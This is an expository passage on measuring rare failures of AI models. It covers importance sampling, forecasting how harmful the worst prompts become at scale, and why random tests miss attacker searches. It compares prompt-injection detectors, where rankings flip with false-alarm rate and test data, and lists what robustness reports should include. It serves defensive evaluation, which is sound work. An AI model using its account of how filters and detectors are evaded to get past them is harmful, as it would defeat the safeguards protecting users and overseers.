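If a model fails on 1 in 100,000 inputs, testing it on 300,000 randomly sampled inputs gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where plain sampling takes too much computation.

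Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a version that alters a model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, then samples answers from the altered model. To correct for the alteration, it weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

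For example, suppose that one answer in ten from the altered model is harmful, and that each of these answers is 100,000 times less likely under the original. A sample of 1,000 answers from the altered model contains about 100 harmful ones, each with a weight of 0.00001. The estimated rate of harmful answers for the original model is then 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. Measuring this rate by sampling the original model directly would take millions of answers. The estimate can be far too low if the original model gives some kinds of harmful answers that the altered one almost never gives.

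*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only the original model. The method repeatedly checks unfinished answers and gives more of the sampling budget to those that seem likely to end in failure.

### Why random trials miss what a search finds

All of these calculations describe failures under a fixed distribution of inputs, but an attacker chooses the inputs. If one phrase in ten million always gets past a filter, testing a million random phrases will probably miss it, but an attacker can search for that phrase.

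The formula for the certified radius shows how misleading random trials can be for images. Suppose that a classifier has a flat boundary and misclassifies one in a million noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25. The distance to the boundary is then 0.25 · Φ⁻¹(0.999999), or about 1.19. The noise has a typical total size of 13.9, almost twelve times as large, but it nearly always fails to cause an error because it is spread over 3,072 dimensions and very little of it points towards the boundary. An attacker who knows the direction needs a change of only 1.19. More random trials would give a more precise estimate of the failure rate, but they wouldn't make an attack any harder.

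### Forecasting from small samples

People who try many different prompts without learning from the results fall between random users and determined attackers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how dangerous the worst of these prompts will be once a model is widely used.

They call the probability that a prompt gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability, p, and convert it into a score:

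ψ = −log(−log p)

For the most dangerous prompts, extreme value theory suggests a nearly straight line between this score and the logarithm of the prompt's rarity. If only one prompt in n has a score of at least ψ, then

log(1/n) = a·ψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit the constants a and b to the ten highest scores in a test and extend the line to larger n.

Suppose that a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The worst has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the tenth worst has 1 in a million, and the others among the top ten lie on the same line. The tenth worst represents the most dangerous prompt in 100, and the worst represents the most dangerous in 1,000. Multiplying the number of prompts by ten has reduced −log p by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the straight line means that it does so again at each further step:

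| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

A developer who took one sample per prompt would almost certainly have seen no failures among the 1,000 prompts. To measure such small probabilities, Jones and colleagues mostly calculated how likely a model was to give one particular harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model. This calculation leaves out other wordings of the same answer. In a smaller experiment, they sampled answers repeatedly and checked them for a telltale keyword. The scores often followed a straight line in that experiment too.

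When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so relying on a single forecast would be risky. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts.

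The forecasts assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that nobody adapts a prompt after seeing the model refuse. When people do adapt their prompts, the forecast failure rates are probably too low. Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts only for deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test, while popular models receive billions of requests a day.

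### Two detectors that swap places

Comparing miss rates can also mislead if one system raises more false alarms than the other. *PromptShield* (2025) tested several detectors of prompt injections on the same data. At its default threshold, Meta's PromptGuard caught 22.8% of the attacks with a false alarm rate of 2.9%. Another detector, InjecGuard, caught 20.4% with a false alarm rate of 1%. At that same 1% rate, PromptGuard caught only 12.8%.

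For a million messages, 1,000 of them attacks, the numbers are as follows:

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, default threshold | 228 | 29,071 |
| PromptGuard, 1% false alarms | 128 | 9,990 |
| InjecGuard, 1% false alarms | 204 | 9,990 |

At its default threshold, PromptGuard catches 24 more attacks than InjecGuard but raises about 19,000 more false alarms, or nearly 800 for each additional attack caught.

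Comparing detectors at one matched false alarm rate isn't enough either, because the order changes again at lower rates. At 0.1% false alarms, PromptGuard caught 9.4% and InjecGuard 6.6%, while at 0.05% they caught 1.5% and 4.3%. A popular summary measure, the area under the curve of detections against false alarms, is higher for PromptGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but most of that area comes from false alarm rates too high for any product. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found a similar reversal between two other detectors when it counted only false alarm rates below 10%.

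The ranking of detectors also depends on the test data. Liu (2026) compared fifteen detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, including PromptGuard and PIGuard. PIGuard gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input Liu checked. At a 1% false alarm rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code, and PromptGuard caught 36.0%. On AgentDojo, which simulates AI agents using tools such as calendars and bank accounts, PIGuard caught 2.1% and PromptGuard 9.5%. PIGuard's public training data contain 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, which probably explains much of its high score there.

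*From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested detection methods on a mixture of unfamiliar data. At a 1% false-alarm rate, every method caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of static attacks, too few to justify automatic blocking.

### What a report should contain

A claim of near-zero failure needs a comparison with an ordinary model that has the same design, data and computing power but no adversarial training. Bunzel recommends that papers on robust image classifiers always report how much accuracy these classifiers lose compared with ordinary ones. The same comparison would help with language models, provided that the same judge scores both versions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that any loss of standard accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are unlikely and mistakes do little harm. Readers can't judge whether the loss is acceptable unless it is reported.

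For a system that can reject inputs, the report should show the whole curve of misses against false alarms, down to the lowest false alarm rate that matters in use. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) compared classifiers at one point on this curve, letting each wrongly reject at most 10% of ordinary images. Developers should choose thresholds on separate data, because choosing them on the test data makes a detector look better than it is. They also need enough harmless examples to measure a low false alarm rate. Liu's main AgentDojo comparison has 585 harmless outputs, so a 1% false alarm rate is only about six false alarms.

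The unit of each rate also matters. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes detectors that divide a document into overlapping windows and flag the whole document if any window looks suspicious. With a false alarm rate of 1% per window and 402 windows, the rate per document is 98% if the windows are independent. Keeping the document rate at 1% would require a rate of about 0.0025% per window. In Liu's tests, PIGuard at its default threshold flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, including a message confirming a new password. These false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

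An attack success rate means little unless readers know how much effort the attack took. A useful report gives the number of attempts, the hours people spent, the computing power used and what the attackers knew about the defence. It also gives the success rate after one, ten and a thousand attempts, because a system that withstands a single attempt may not withstand a persistent attacker. For attacks on images, the equivalent is a curve showing how accuracy falls as the attacker is allowed to change the image more.

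People should check a sample of the supposed failures, because an attack can change the correct answer. Bartoldson and colleagues found that this had happened in more than a quarter of the CIFAR-10 failures they examined. For language models, the check should establish whether the model's answer helps with the original request. Nasr and colleagues verified their successful attacks by hand because automatic judges can also be manipulated.

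Finally, testers should report results separately for each class, attack type and kind of harmless request. *WAInjectBench* (2025) found that detectors were fairly good at catching injections that contained explicit instructions, but that performance varied widely between attacks. An overall average therefore depends mostly on which attacks the testers included. Each group must also be large enough to support a conclusion. A model that refuses none of XSTest's 25 harmless requests of one type could still have a refusal rate of about 11% for that type.
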